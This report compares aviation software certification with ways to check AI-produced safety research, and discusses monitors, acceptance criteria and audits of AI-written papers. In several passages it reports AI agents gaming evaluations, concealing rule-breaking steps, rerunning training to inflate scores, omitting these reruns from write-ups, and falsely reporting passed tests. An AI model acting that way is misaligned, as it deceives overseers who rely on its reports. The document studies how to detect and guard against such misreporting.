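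A pass on one image is weak evidence that a runway network will pass on the next, and this is a more serious problem than randomness. A tester can assume that the spoiler software treats 95 and 96 knots alike because the requirement puts them in the same class, but nobody has a comparable list of the images that a network treats alike. Zietsman argues that DO-178C breaks down for AI because AI systems are non-deterministic. That is true of language models that choose their words partly at random, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the outputs of a trained network are neither random nor unpredictable. A runway network whose weights no longer change will normally give the same outline every time it receives the same image.

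### The European substitute, step by step

EASA calls its substitute "learning assurance" and set it out most fully in a concept paper of March 2024. It means planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements, perform well on data not used in training, and tolerate small disturbances in its input.

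The applicant first defines the conditions of use. It sets an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed "operational design domain", a set of parameters with permitted ranges, for the part that contains the network. For the runway system, these parameters might include distance, visibility, the height of the sun and camera blur from vibration. Ranges can depend on one another, so the greatest permitted distance might be shorter in haze. Experts review whether the list is complete and the ranges are right. This partly replaces the missing low-level requirements, since the applicant specifies the conditions in which the network has to recognise a runway instead of explaining how to recognise one.

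Developers may revise the domain as they learn what the network can do, and EASA lets them restrict it to the conditions in which the network performs well enough. A company whose network fails in snow can exclude snow, which is honest as long as pilots also stop relying on the system in snow.

The applicant must then specify the accuracy and resolution of the images, how people label them, how to trace them to their origin, and how to protect them from corruption. The images must also cover the domain and represent it fairly. If there are too few pictures of wet runways at dusk, the applicant can collect more, alter existing ones or generate synthetic ones. It needs three separate data sets: training data to adjust the weights, validation data to compare candidate models, and test data for the final assessment. EASA suggests that a low-criticality system might be allowed some overlap between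 the test data and the other two sets.

Choices about data can affect safety as much as choices about code. Suppose an engineer discards blurred images as outliers because they slow down training. The network may then perform badly when rain covers the lens. EASA therefore applies DO-178C's rule on derived requirements to data preparation and model training, so derived requirements that arise in those steps also go back to the safety engineers.

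The third step is to control the training. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the applicant must record the whole process so that an auditor can trace a particular model back to its data and training runs. The training software needs qualification only if the applicant wants credit for it. EASA prefers applicants to rely on it as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished model, much as avionics teams usually test a compiler's output instead of qualifying the compiler. After training, the model moves from powerful computers to a small flight computer, which may round numbers differently. The applicant must show that the move does not degrade the model's behaviour.

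### What a test on held-out data can establish

The fourth step replaces a pass or fail against each low-level requirement with a statistical limit on errors. Suppose the runway network makes 50 errors on 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.5%. The true rate could be higher. Its 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which 50 or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Writing C(10,000, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 10,000, the limit is the solution of

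Σ C(10,000, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)^(10,000 − *k*) = 0.05, summed from *k* = 0 to 50

This gives *p* ≈ 0.63%. The calculation assumes that the images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as real flights, and neither is easy to achieve. If the 10,000 images come from 100 landings, low sun on one approach could spoil every image from it, so the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 10,000. Even if the network handled all 100 landings perfectly, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 3% of landings. To show with the same confidence that it fails on fewer than one landing in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 landings without a failure.

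EASA asks for such limits on how well performance generalises and for tests with noise and unusual inputs, but it leaves the choice of methods largely to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that how to achieve the objectives is an open question, because EASA does not specify the tools and processes.

The last step is monitoring in service. The system should detect when conditions leave the design domain or an image looks unlike anything in the training data. The operator also keeps recordings so engineers can investigate incidents and notice gradual changes, such as airports switching to a different type of runway lamp. EASA's November 2025 proposal, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, would not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Developers retrain it offline and introduce each new version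 through controlled change. The FDA's predetermined change control plans, by contrast, let medical device makers get some retraining approved in advance.

The following table compares this process with the conventional one.

| Conventional practice | What happens to it for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Assessing hazards and classifying failures | Survives, with new kinds of failure to consider |
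| Validating system requirements | Survives |
| Sending derived requirements to safety engineers | Survives, and now covers data and training |
| Controlling versions and changes | Survives, and now covers data sets and training runs |
| DO-178C for the code that runs the network | Survives |
| Low-level requirements | Replaced by the design domain, data requirements and performance targets |
| Trace links from requirements to code | Replaced by links from data through training to the finished model |
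| Requirements-based tests of each function | Replaced by statistical tests on independent data |
| Structural coverage | Dropped for the weights, because any input exercises them all |
| Finding code that serves no requirement | Dropped for the weights; robustness tests and monitoring look for unwanted behaviour instead |

The losses at the bottom of the table are serious because they make it harder to find behaviour that nobody requested. In conventional software, the team can find it by looking for unexercised branches and untraceable routines. With a network, the team has to provoke the behaviour in a test or wait for it to appear in service. EASA acknowledges that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, and asks applicants to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. One option is run-time assurance, in which a simpler mechanism watches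 the network and limits the harm if it misbehaves. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examined this approach and still concluded that safe use in critical systems needs significant advances in assurance and certification.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA grades AI by how much authority it has, on a scale separate from the software levels A to E. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act under a person's full oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. Under the 2024 concept paper, EASA will at first limit networks trained on labelled data to software levels C and D, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to software level D. Engineers may not assign a lower software level to software inside the machine-learning part on the grounds that something else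 guards against its failure.

These papers are guidance. The first proposed rules are in NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work cooperatively with them (Level 2). Comments had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to them or published a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and Level 3.

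The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the proposal could go too far. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. On a strict reading, the second condition would rule out most large networks, however well they performed in tests.

The joint industry standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A committee has been working on it since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that publication was due in June 2026. It was not published by then, and in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

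The FAA published a roadmap in 2024 but no detailed rules. It prefers to use existing procedures unless they are clearly inadequate, and to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project, in which Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The software is Level D, and the FAA agreed with Collins on how to show that it complies. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which can presumably supply the right answer for any test input. That makes it a much easier case than runway recognition, where people have to label every image.

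| Framework | Status | Admits | Excludes for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; responses to comments pending in September | AI that assists people or acts under their oversight | Advanced automation, learning in service, the most critical uses |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due at the end of December | Networks trained offline on labelled data, up to Level C | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning, learning in service |
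| FAA roadmap | In force as a strategy; approval case by case | Fixed models, starting with low-risk uses | Models that learn in service |

These limits differ for air traffic control, where the draft standard would allow software one grade more critical than EASA's 2024 paper would. The FAA also objects that the draft focuses on the development process and gives too little attention to the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and show that the deployed system meets them. The objection is reasonable, since a careful team can still train a bad network. But tests of the finished model are only as good as the test data, and a reviewer has to look at the development process to judge the data.

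No framework in the table yet offers a general route for a neural network at Level A, the level of the spoiler software.

### Approval by explicit argument

McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, argue that a fact is evidence only when it is a premise in an argument for some conclusion, usually alongside unstated premises. They suggest finding the unstated premises by imagining a well-informed opponent who accepts the fact but denies the conclusion, and asking what that person might believe.

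The runway company might claim that its network will work in service because it found the runway in 99.5% of test images. A critic could accept the figure and still suspect that some test images were also in the training set, that nearly all came from dry airports, or that the flight computer runs the model differently. EASA's objectives on data independence, representativeness and deployment address these doubts. The list therefore contains an unstated argument, as DO-178C's list did before NASA researchers reconstructed the argument behind it.

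In an assurance case, the applicant presents a claim, the evidence, and a written argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim (Rushby 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). The argument usually has several layers. For example, the claim "the system is safe to use on approach" might rest on the claims "the network finds the runway within its design domain" and "the display goes blank outside that domain", each of which needs its own evidence.

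In practice, the applicant rather than a committee chooses the evidence and has to defend the choice. This helps with new technology that no committee has considered. The explicit reasoning also makes it easier to change methods. Rushby examined seven DO-178C objectives for reviewing high-level requirements. Two of them establish the main point, that the high-level requirements include everything in the system requirements and add nothing else. At least some of the other five, such as checking that each requirement is verifiable, increase confidence in those two. An applicant with a new review method could use this analysis to work out what the method has to achieve.

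The disadvantage is that somebody has to judge each argument afresh. Rushby finds no satisfactory or generally agreed way to do this for arguments that fall short of proof, as nearly all safety arguments do. An inspector can check a list of objectives more consistently, even without knowing why each one is there.

### The Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties are an attempt to give such arguments a fixed target. They came out of work that the FAA supported in the 2010s, and Holloway explained them in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). An applicant would have to show that its product has three properties:

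- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the developers defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The faults in the spoiler example fall under different Overarching Properties. Typing AND instead of OR violates correctness. RAISE_PANELS, the routine with no requirement, raises a question of innocuity. Under DO-178C, the team would have to remove it or justify it with a requirement, but under the Overarching Properties it could stay if the applicant showed it was harmless. The missing requirement to retract the spoilers when the pilots decide to take off again violates intent.

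Intent is the most important addition, because DO-178C leaves most of it to other engineers and the worst failures have come from mistakes in intent. An applicant arguing for intent on the 737 MAX would have had to explain why MCAS could acceptably act on one sensor. But Boeing already had an answer based on its assumptions about how pilots would respond, so having to state the argument would have helped only if someone had then challenged those assumptions.

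The properties apply to a neural network as worded, which is much of their appeal. For the runway system, the design domain and performance targets would support intent, and the statistical tests would support correctness. Innocuity is harder to support because, while an engineer can identify and study RAISE_PANELS, a network has no separate part that produces its unwanted behaviour. When McCardel and colleagues wrote in 2023, the FAA was still paying for research on how to use the properties in novel examples, and that project funded part of their work.

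### The Nimrod objection

The best-known example used against approval by argument is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air duct. BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case (an assurance case about safety) only the year before.

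The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and found that it had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. The defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without examining it properly. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so people treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

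Critics of safety cases say that an applicant who has to argue that a product is safe will look for evidence that supports the claim and overlook evidence against it. A long, well-organised document can then make everyone more confident without making the aircraft safer.

Defenders reply that the review condemned this safety case, not the method. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, giving the people who operate the aircraft a larger part in them, and renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Defenders can add that a team can tick off a list of objectives as thoughtlessly as it can write an argument.

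The reply shows that safety cases need not be worthless. It does less to answer the worry about bias, which Rushby also treats as a central problem in judging safety cases. The imaginary opponent that McCardel and colleagues propose is one way to counter that bias. Such an opponent could have accepted that the Nimrod had flown safely for 30 years and still denied that it was safe, because its fuel seals were ageing and engineers had added the hot-air duct and in-flight refuelling equipment after the aircraft was designed. To answer, the safety team would have had to inspect the places where fuel could reach the duct.

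## What can be carried over to AI-produced safety research

Aviation's practices carry over to a research result to the extent that someone can specify in advance what the result has to do. DO-178C's chain of evidence can't be completed for a neural network that detects runways, because nobody can write down in detail how to recognise a runway. Some research has the same problem, because the work consists of finding out what the result has to do.

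### Five kinds of result

| Kind of result | Criteria fixed first | Two-way tracing | Tests derived from the criteria | Independent checking | Controlled change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with a stated job, such as a monitor or an evaluation suite | Yes | Yes, between requirements, code and tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement or replication | Yes | Yes, between numbers and logs | Yes, through the planned analysis | Yes, by rerunning it | Yes |
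| Comparison of training methods | For the measure of success, but not for the method | Yes | Yes, on hidden scenarios | Yes, though retraining can be expensive | Yes |
| Safety argument | For the main claim and some of the evidence | Yes, between premises and evidence | Only for premises that someone can test | Yes, but the verdict is a judgement | Yes |
| New concept | No | Only for the examples behind it | No | By criticism | Only for versions of the definition |

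A monitor that watches a coding agent for sabotage is software with a stated job, so its users can require it to flag at least 95% of planted attacks and at most 1% of harmless sessions. If the monitor contains a language model, they can replace low-level requirements with statistical limits, as EASA does for neural networks. To specify a measurement, researchers have to define the quantity, the cases to sample and the analysis. A replication is easier to specify because the original study supplies most of these definitions.

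Researchers comparing training methods can specify in advance how to judge a method, but not the method itself, because inventing it is the research. DO-178C similarly leaves engineers free to try out designs.

A safety argument, for example that a model is safe to release, is harder to check because someone has to judge whether the premises are enough. None of the work on alignment safety cases listed in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) had gone through formal peer review. Outsiders can still review such arguments, as in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could lead to badly misleading safety cases even if no AI agent is sabotaging it, partly because the results share assumptions and methods. Tracing can help reveal this kind of overlap. If reviewers trace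 ten premises back to their data and arrive at the same benchmark each time, they have much less evidence than ten independent premises would provide.

A new concept, such as a definition of deception for AI systems, has no criteria to meet until someone has proposed it.

### Acceptance criteria for an invented claim

Suppose a company's coding agent sometimes reports that tests passed when some failed. A team of AI agents claims that its new training method cuts these false reports below 0.1%. If the claim is right, the company will accept the agent's code without having a person rerun the tests.

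Before the scored run, someone outside the team writes the acceptance criteria and records them as a baseline. If the team wrote them, it could choose criteria it already knew it would meet.

| Criterion | Text |
|---|---|
| C-1 Metric | Each task contains at least one test that cannot pass. A trial fails if the agent marks the tests as passed. |
| C-2 Scenarios | There are 3,000 tasks, with one trial each. People outside the team write them, and the team never sees them. |
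| C-3 Limit | There are no failures in the 3,000 trials. |
| C-4 Capability | The old and new agents attempt the same 3,000 ordinary tasks. The 95% lower limit on the change in success rate is above −2 percentage points. |
| C-5 True passes | When all tests do pass on an ordinary task, the new agent marks them as passed at least 98% of the time. |
| C-6 Runs | There is one scored run of one model, trained with a random seed chosen beforehand. The evaluator may repeat a trial that crashes before the agent starts. A later crash counts as a failure. |

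Without C-5, an agent that never marked a test as passed would get a perfect score. C-1 also defines what the 0.1% is a percentage of. False reports should be rarer in everyday work, where many tasks give the agent no opportunity to make one.

The number of trials follows from the limit. With no failures in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05:

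*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%

With 2,994 trials, the limit would be just above 0.1%. The evaluator could also allow a few failures in a larger test.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.05% | If it is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| 9,200 | 4 | 5% | 51% | 96% |

All three designs protect the company equally well against a method whose failure rate is right at the 0.1% limit. But under the smallest design, a model with half the permitted failure rate would still fail the test 78% of the time. A team that fails through bad luck will want to try again, and each new attempt raises the chance of passing by luck. If a team tests 20 models that each have a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

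The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the evaluator notices every failure. Running 100 tasks 30 times each would be much weaker evidence than running 3,000 different tasks, for the same reason that a tester learns little about other landings from many images of one landing. In this example, a program can read the agent's mark. If a language model had to judge free-form reports instead, and caught only 90% of the false ones, detecting no failures in 3,000 trials would support a limit of about 0.11%.

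Researchers in medicine and psychology already preregister studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. In certification, an authority also has to agree to the plan and can refuse approval if the results fall short.

### A real project with similar safeguards

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. Before each training run, an agent wrote a short paper, without results, that described the method, data and training settings. The system then froze the text so the agent could not revise its explanation to suit the outcome.

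One AI monitor read the code and approved it only if it followed the rules, for example by using no benchmark data. Any later edit to the code cancelled the approval. Another monitor rejected any paper that misdescribed the code or left out something needed to repeat the run. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were trying to improve on but never saw the test questions, and the operating system hid another benchmark from them entirely. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

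Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent trajectories and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method so that noise might raise its score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some concealed a step that broke the rules. The true share could be higher, especially since the monitor that read the code was the same model as the agents and may have shared their blind spots.

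The project also shows how to handle selection bias. Chen and colleagues warn that their best score is biased upwards because it was the highest of roughly 150. They used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the winner. They tested the winner on simulated conversations instead, which had played no part in the choice.

Their capability rule is weaker than C-4, which requires the team to show that any capability loss is small. They disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any capability benchmark fell entirely below the original model's. On a benchmark of 200 questions that the original model answers with 70% accuracy, accuracy would have to fall by about 13 percentage points to disqualify the method. A small benchmark therefore makes their rule easier to pass and C-4 harder.

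### Tracing each sentence to a run

After the run, the hypothetical team writes up its results, and an auditor builds a trace matrix that links each sentence of the write-up to the criteria, logs and model versions behind it. The auditor also traces in the other direction, from the evaluator's list of runs to the sentences that report them.

| Sentence in the write-up | Criterion | Run and outcome | Model | Finding |
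|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The original agent gave false reports on 2.1% of tasks." | C-1 | R-3: 63 of 3,000 | M-0 | Supported |
| "The trained agent gave none on 3,000 unseen tasks." | C-1 to C-3 | R-14: 0 of 3,000 | M-7 | Supported |
| "Success on ordinary tasks fell by 0.5 percentage points." | C-4 | R-15: lower limit −1.5 points | M-7 | Supported |
| "The agent has learned to check the test log before it reports." | None | None | None | **Unsupported claim** |
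| None | C-1, C-6 | R-11: 4 of 3,000 | M-6, same method with another seed | **Unreported run** |

The unsupported claim resembles a requirement with no test. It sounds plausible, and a reader might rely on it to predict how the agent will behave with other tools. The team can delete the claim, present it as a guess, or test it. They could start by counting how often the agent opens the log, but they would need another experiment to show that opening the log prevents false reports.

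The unreported run resembles RAISE_PANELS, the spoiler routine that traced to no requirement. Every reported number is accurate, but the team tested two models and wrote about the better one. Together, the two models had 4 failures in 6,000 trials, which gives an upper limit of about 0.15%, too high to support the claim that the method cuts false reports below 0.1%. M-7 itself may meet that threshold, but the team picked it after seeing both scores, so someone would have to test it again on new tasks. The auditor could find R-11 only because the evaluator's computer logged every run automatically. The team's own list might have omitted it.

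*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores, although their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention them at all, so a reader who had only the write-ups could not have known the extent of the reruns. Both write-ups also described the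 techniques in detail without making clear that they did little or already existed.

### What a link has to point to

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the evidence they need. A citation needs a real source whose content matches the description. A number needs a recorded output, and a description of a method needs the code that implements it. A conclusion needs supporting claims and sound reasoning from them. The sentence about checking the test log is a conclusion, so a link to one log entry would not be enough, even if the agent had opened the log in that session.

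A number can also appear in the logs and still not support the claim it is attached to. One AI-written paper that Meng and colleagues audited reported a score of 25.39, but the run that selected the submitted code had scored 22.79. The 25.39 came from a side experiment on a variant of the method. An auditor who checked only whether 25.39 appeared in the logs would have accepted it. The link has to identify the run and the code version, which is why the matrix has a column for the model.

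AI systems can record such links as they write. ScientistOne, which Meng and colleagues built at Google, tags each sentence containing a number with the log line the number came from, and a program checks the number against that line. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as a mention of a GPU's memory size, and manual inspection found at most four real mismatches.

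### Reruns and amendments

An independent checker can choose how much of the work to repeat. Recounting the failures from the raw logs takes minutes and catches misreported numbers. Testing the saved model on 3,000 new tasks also catches lucky results and tasks that leaked to the team. Retraining a model from the written method catches undocumented steps and is the only one of these checks that tests the method as well as the model.

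The plan has to specify in advance what counts as agreement. A model with a true failure rate of 0.02% is well within the limit, but it has a 45% chance of at least one failure in the second set of 3,000 trials. If one failure overturned the result, the company would often reject good work. The plan could instead pool the two runs and allow one failure in 6,000 trials, which gives an upper limit of about 0.08%. Two failures would raise the upper limit to just over 0.1%.

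Plans also need a way to change. Suppose an auditor finds 40 of the 3,000 hidden tasks in the agent's training data. Without them, the clean result covers 2,960 trials and supports a limit of 0.101%, so the claim narrowly fails. In a numbered amendment, the evaluator gives the reason for the change, records who has seen which results, and orders 40 new tasks. Someone outside the team approves the amendment before anyone runs the new tasks. The old results stay in the record. If the team changes the metric after seeing the outcome, it can report the new analysis as exploratory, but it needs fresh tasks before the company can rely on that analysis.

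Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, followed a similar rule in experiments on AI auditors. Dong fixed the hypotheses and stopping rules before the first model call, numbered the planned departures, and labelled later analyses as post hoc. Five hypotheses failed by their own rules, and Dong reported them as failures.

Changes still need to be controlled after the company accepts the result, because the evidence is about M-7 used with particular instructions and test tools. Zietsman proposes that documents governing AI systems, such as system prompts, should list the events that end their validity. A research result could come with a similar list. If the company retrained the agent, the 0.1% claim would lapse until someone showed that it still held.

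### What audits of AI-written research have found

Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers by five AI research systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between clouds.

| System | Papers whose reported score held up | Papers whose method matched the code | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
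| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |

The auditors built the system that came out best, and they had to modify some of the others heavily to run them on these problems, which they acknowledge partly explains AI Scientist-v2's poor match between method and code. The failures are still informative because they have different causes. AutoResearchClaw wrote its papers without access to the logic of its final code, so it invented descriptions of the algorithms. Even ScientistOne described one simple routing program as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, although the program never called one.

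Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined 188 repositories from another automated research system. They could not check 92 of them, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. In 28 of the other 96, they found at least one mismatch between the report and the code, such as a substantially different algorithm or leakage of test data into training. Only 33 reproduced their reported numbers, and 8 of those also had a mismatch that rerunning the code would not have caught.

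### How well AI auditors do the checking

People cannot read every log of every AI-written paper, so whether these checks are feasible depends partly on automated auditors. Their accuracy depends heavily on the material they are given. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked a language model to detect flaws such as selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. They also found that the two AI research systems they tested chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data, which a reader cannot tell from a finished paper.

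Conventional programs and AI auditors catch different faults. In one of Dong's experiments, a program checked whether the numbers in a report matched the results file and the run log. It flagged all 49 reports with an inconsistency, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of them. A team could therefore run the program on every report and use the AI auditor for errors the program cannot detect.

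AI auditors also raise many false alarms. Dong had one check programs that each carried out a single step of a scientific problem. When the auditor was given the description of the whole problem, it flagged 69% of the correct programs as faulty, partly because they did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the task to name the step, false alarms fell to 36%, but the auditor also caught fewer of the faulty programs, 73% instead of 88%. Shen and colleagues' auditing tool reached the right overall verdict on 71% of repositories. At these error rates, an AI auditor is useful for deciding where people should look, but a company should not rely on a result just because an AI auditor approved it.

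One conference has tried this division of labour on real submissions. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used an AI agent to audit 36 accepted papers before publication. For each of 133 tables and figures, authors gave the command that reproduces it, the expected output and the tolerance, much as a test case has an expected result. Human reviewers approved each request before it went to the authors, and a paper with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings.

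The agent's first attempt to reproduce a result failed for 85 of the 133, but in 68 of those cases it found no reason to ask the authors for anything, for example because the experiment took too long to run or needed private data. In three of the 48 successful cases, the authors still had something to clarify or repair. The reviewers raised 20 issues in all and eventually closed every one, although some results were still not fully reproduced. The audit therefore found and corrected problems, but a paper could pass it without having reproducible results.

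Authors' explanations can also sway the auditor. When Dong and colleagues repeated audits with blank checklists, the auditing agent inspected different code and made different requests. An AI team that writes its own checklist could use it to steer the audit away from a weak result. An auditor of high-stakes work should therefore also run the audit without the team's explanations.

### Matching the checks to the reliance

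Applying every check to every result would waste most of the effort, since most experiments only help a team decide what to try next. Aviation avoids this with its software levels. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for safety research that follows the same principle and requires stricter evidence for claims whose failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. The code aims to make research auditable and does not certify that any AI system is safe.

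In a pilot for that proposal, Navaie looked at ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even so, independent checking is evidently not routine.

The claim about false test reports could be graded by consequence as follows. Each row adds to the checks in the rows above it.

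| How others use the result | Closest software level | Added checks | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team chooses its next experiment | E | Automatic logging of every run | Storage |
| Other researchers build on it | D | A trace matrix, a recount from the logs and an automated audit | Some computing and a few hours of reading |
| The company relies on it alongside other safeguards | C or B | Criteria written by outsiders, hidden tasks and a second run on new tasks | 6,000 hidden tasks and the trials on them |
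| The company relies on it alone, and an error could cause severe harm | A | Retraining by another team, and human review of the criteria and raw data by people whom the developers do not choose or pay | Roughly a second project |

The last row mostly adds independence, as the step from Level B to Level A does in DO-178C. Its cost depends heavily on the size of the model. In Chen and colleagues' project, each method trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU and an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, so a second team could retrain the winning models very cheaply. For the largest models, the company might have to retrain a smaller model instead and test the original on new tasks, which would leave some doubt about the method.

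The people who rely on a result should set its grade, because the researchers who produced it would save work by choosing a low one. The grade can also rise later. A minor finding about false reports might sit in a team's notes for months before the company uses it to decide to stop checking the agent's code by hand. The company can still arrange a recount, a second run or an outside review at that point, but it cannot set criteria in advance for a run that has already happened or recover logs that nobody kept. Logging and a short dated plan are therefore worthwhile even for experiments that seem unimportant. If a team has neither, the company should treat the old result as a reason to run a new test and base its decision on that test.

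## Where open-ended research breaks the comparison

The claim about false test reports was a good candidate for certification because outsiders could define a false report in advance and plant tests that were bound to fail. Suppose the same company asks its AI agents the harder question of whether the coding agent would behave worse if it concluded nobody was checking its work. A wrong answer could do much more damage, but nobody can write acceptance criteria yet because nobody knows what form the answer will take.

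Certification depends on at least six conditions, which hold reasonably well for most aircraft software and often fail for a question like this one:

1. Someone other than the developer supplies the requirements before the work starts.
2. Testers can find out what the correct result is.
3. Behaviour that nobody asked for is a fault.
4. Developers try to meet the requirement and do not tune the product to the test.
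5. The product behaves the same way in tests as in use.
6. New products resemble old ones, and people notice and investigate failures.

### Finding the question

For the spoilers, systems engineers defined "on the ground" before any programmer started. The agents studying unchecked behaviour have to work out what "unchecked" means during the research. They might first tell the coding agent that logging is off and find no change in its behaviour. A team held to the original criteria would report no effect and stop there. But the agents might later notice that the coding agent cuts corners on tasks so long that no reviewer would plausibly read the whole log. They would then have a better question, whether the coding agent behaves worse when checking is impractical, and finding that question would have been most of the research.

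The best reply is to separate exploration from confirmation. While exploring, the agents may change the question every day, as long as a computer logs every run. Once the agents have a definite claim, people outside the team write criteria for it and test it on new tasks. The team can also treat each change of question like a derived requirement, recording the reason and sending the new question to the people who will rely on the answer. They may know something the team does not, such as that the company never gives the agent such long tasks.

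This protects the company against false answers much more than against poor questions, since a team can explore badly and then confirm something trivial to a high standard. The people who receive the new question also have to be able to judge it. A safety engineer can work out whether an aircraft has another 4 metres of runway to spare, but if the agents invent a new concept of "unchecked", perhaps nobody else has thought about it.

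### Testing without an answer key

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine the correct result. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) explains that many programs lack one, and calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. People often write a program because they do not know the answer. Testers can still use partial substitutes, each of which has a counterpart in research.

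| Substitute for an oracle | Version for the question about unchecked behaviour | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write a second program independently and compare the outputs | A second team studies the question separately | Both teams may make the same mistake, especially if they use similar models |
| Try simple cases with known answers | Train a small model to misbehave when unchecked, and see whether the method detects it | Planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arose by itself |
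| Reject outputs that cannot be right | Check that the verdict stays the same when someone rewords the tasks | A method can be consistent and wrong |

Software testers do not have perfect oracles either. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics, which sometimes lead a tester to pass a faulty program or fail a sound one. Software and research therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large, because a tester who is unsure about the 60-knot threshold can read the requirement or ask whoever wrote it, while a researcher who doubts a finding about unchecked behaviour has nobody to ask.

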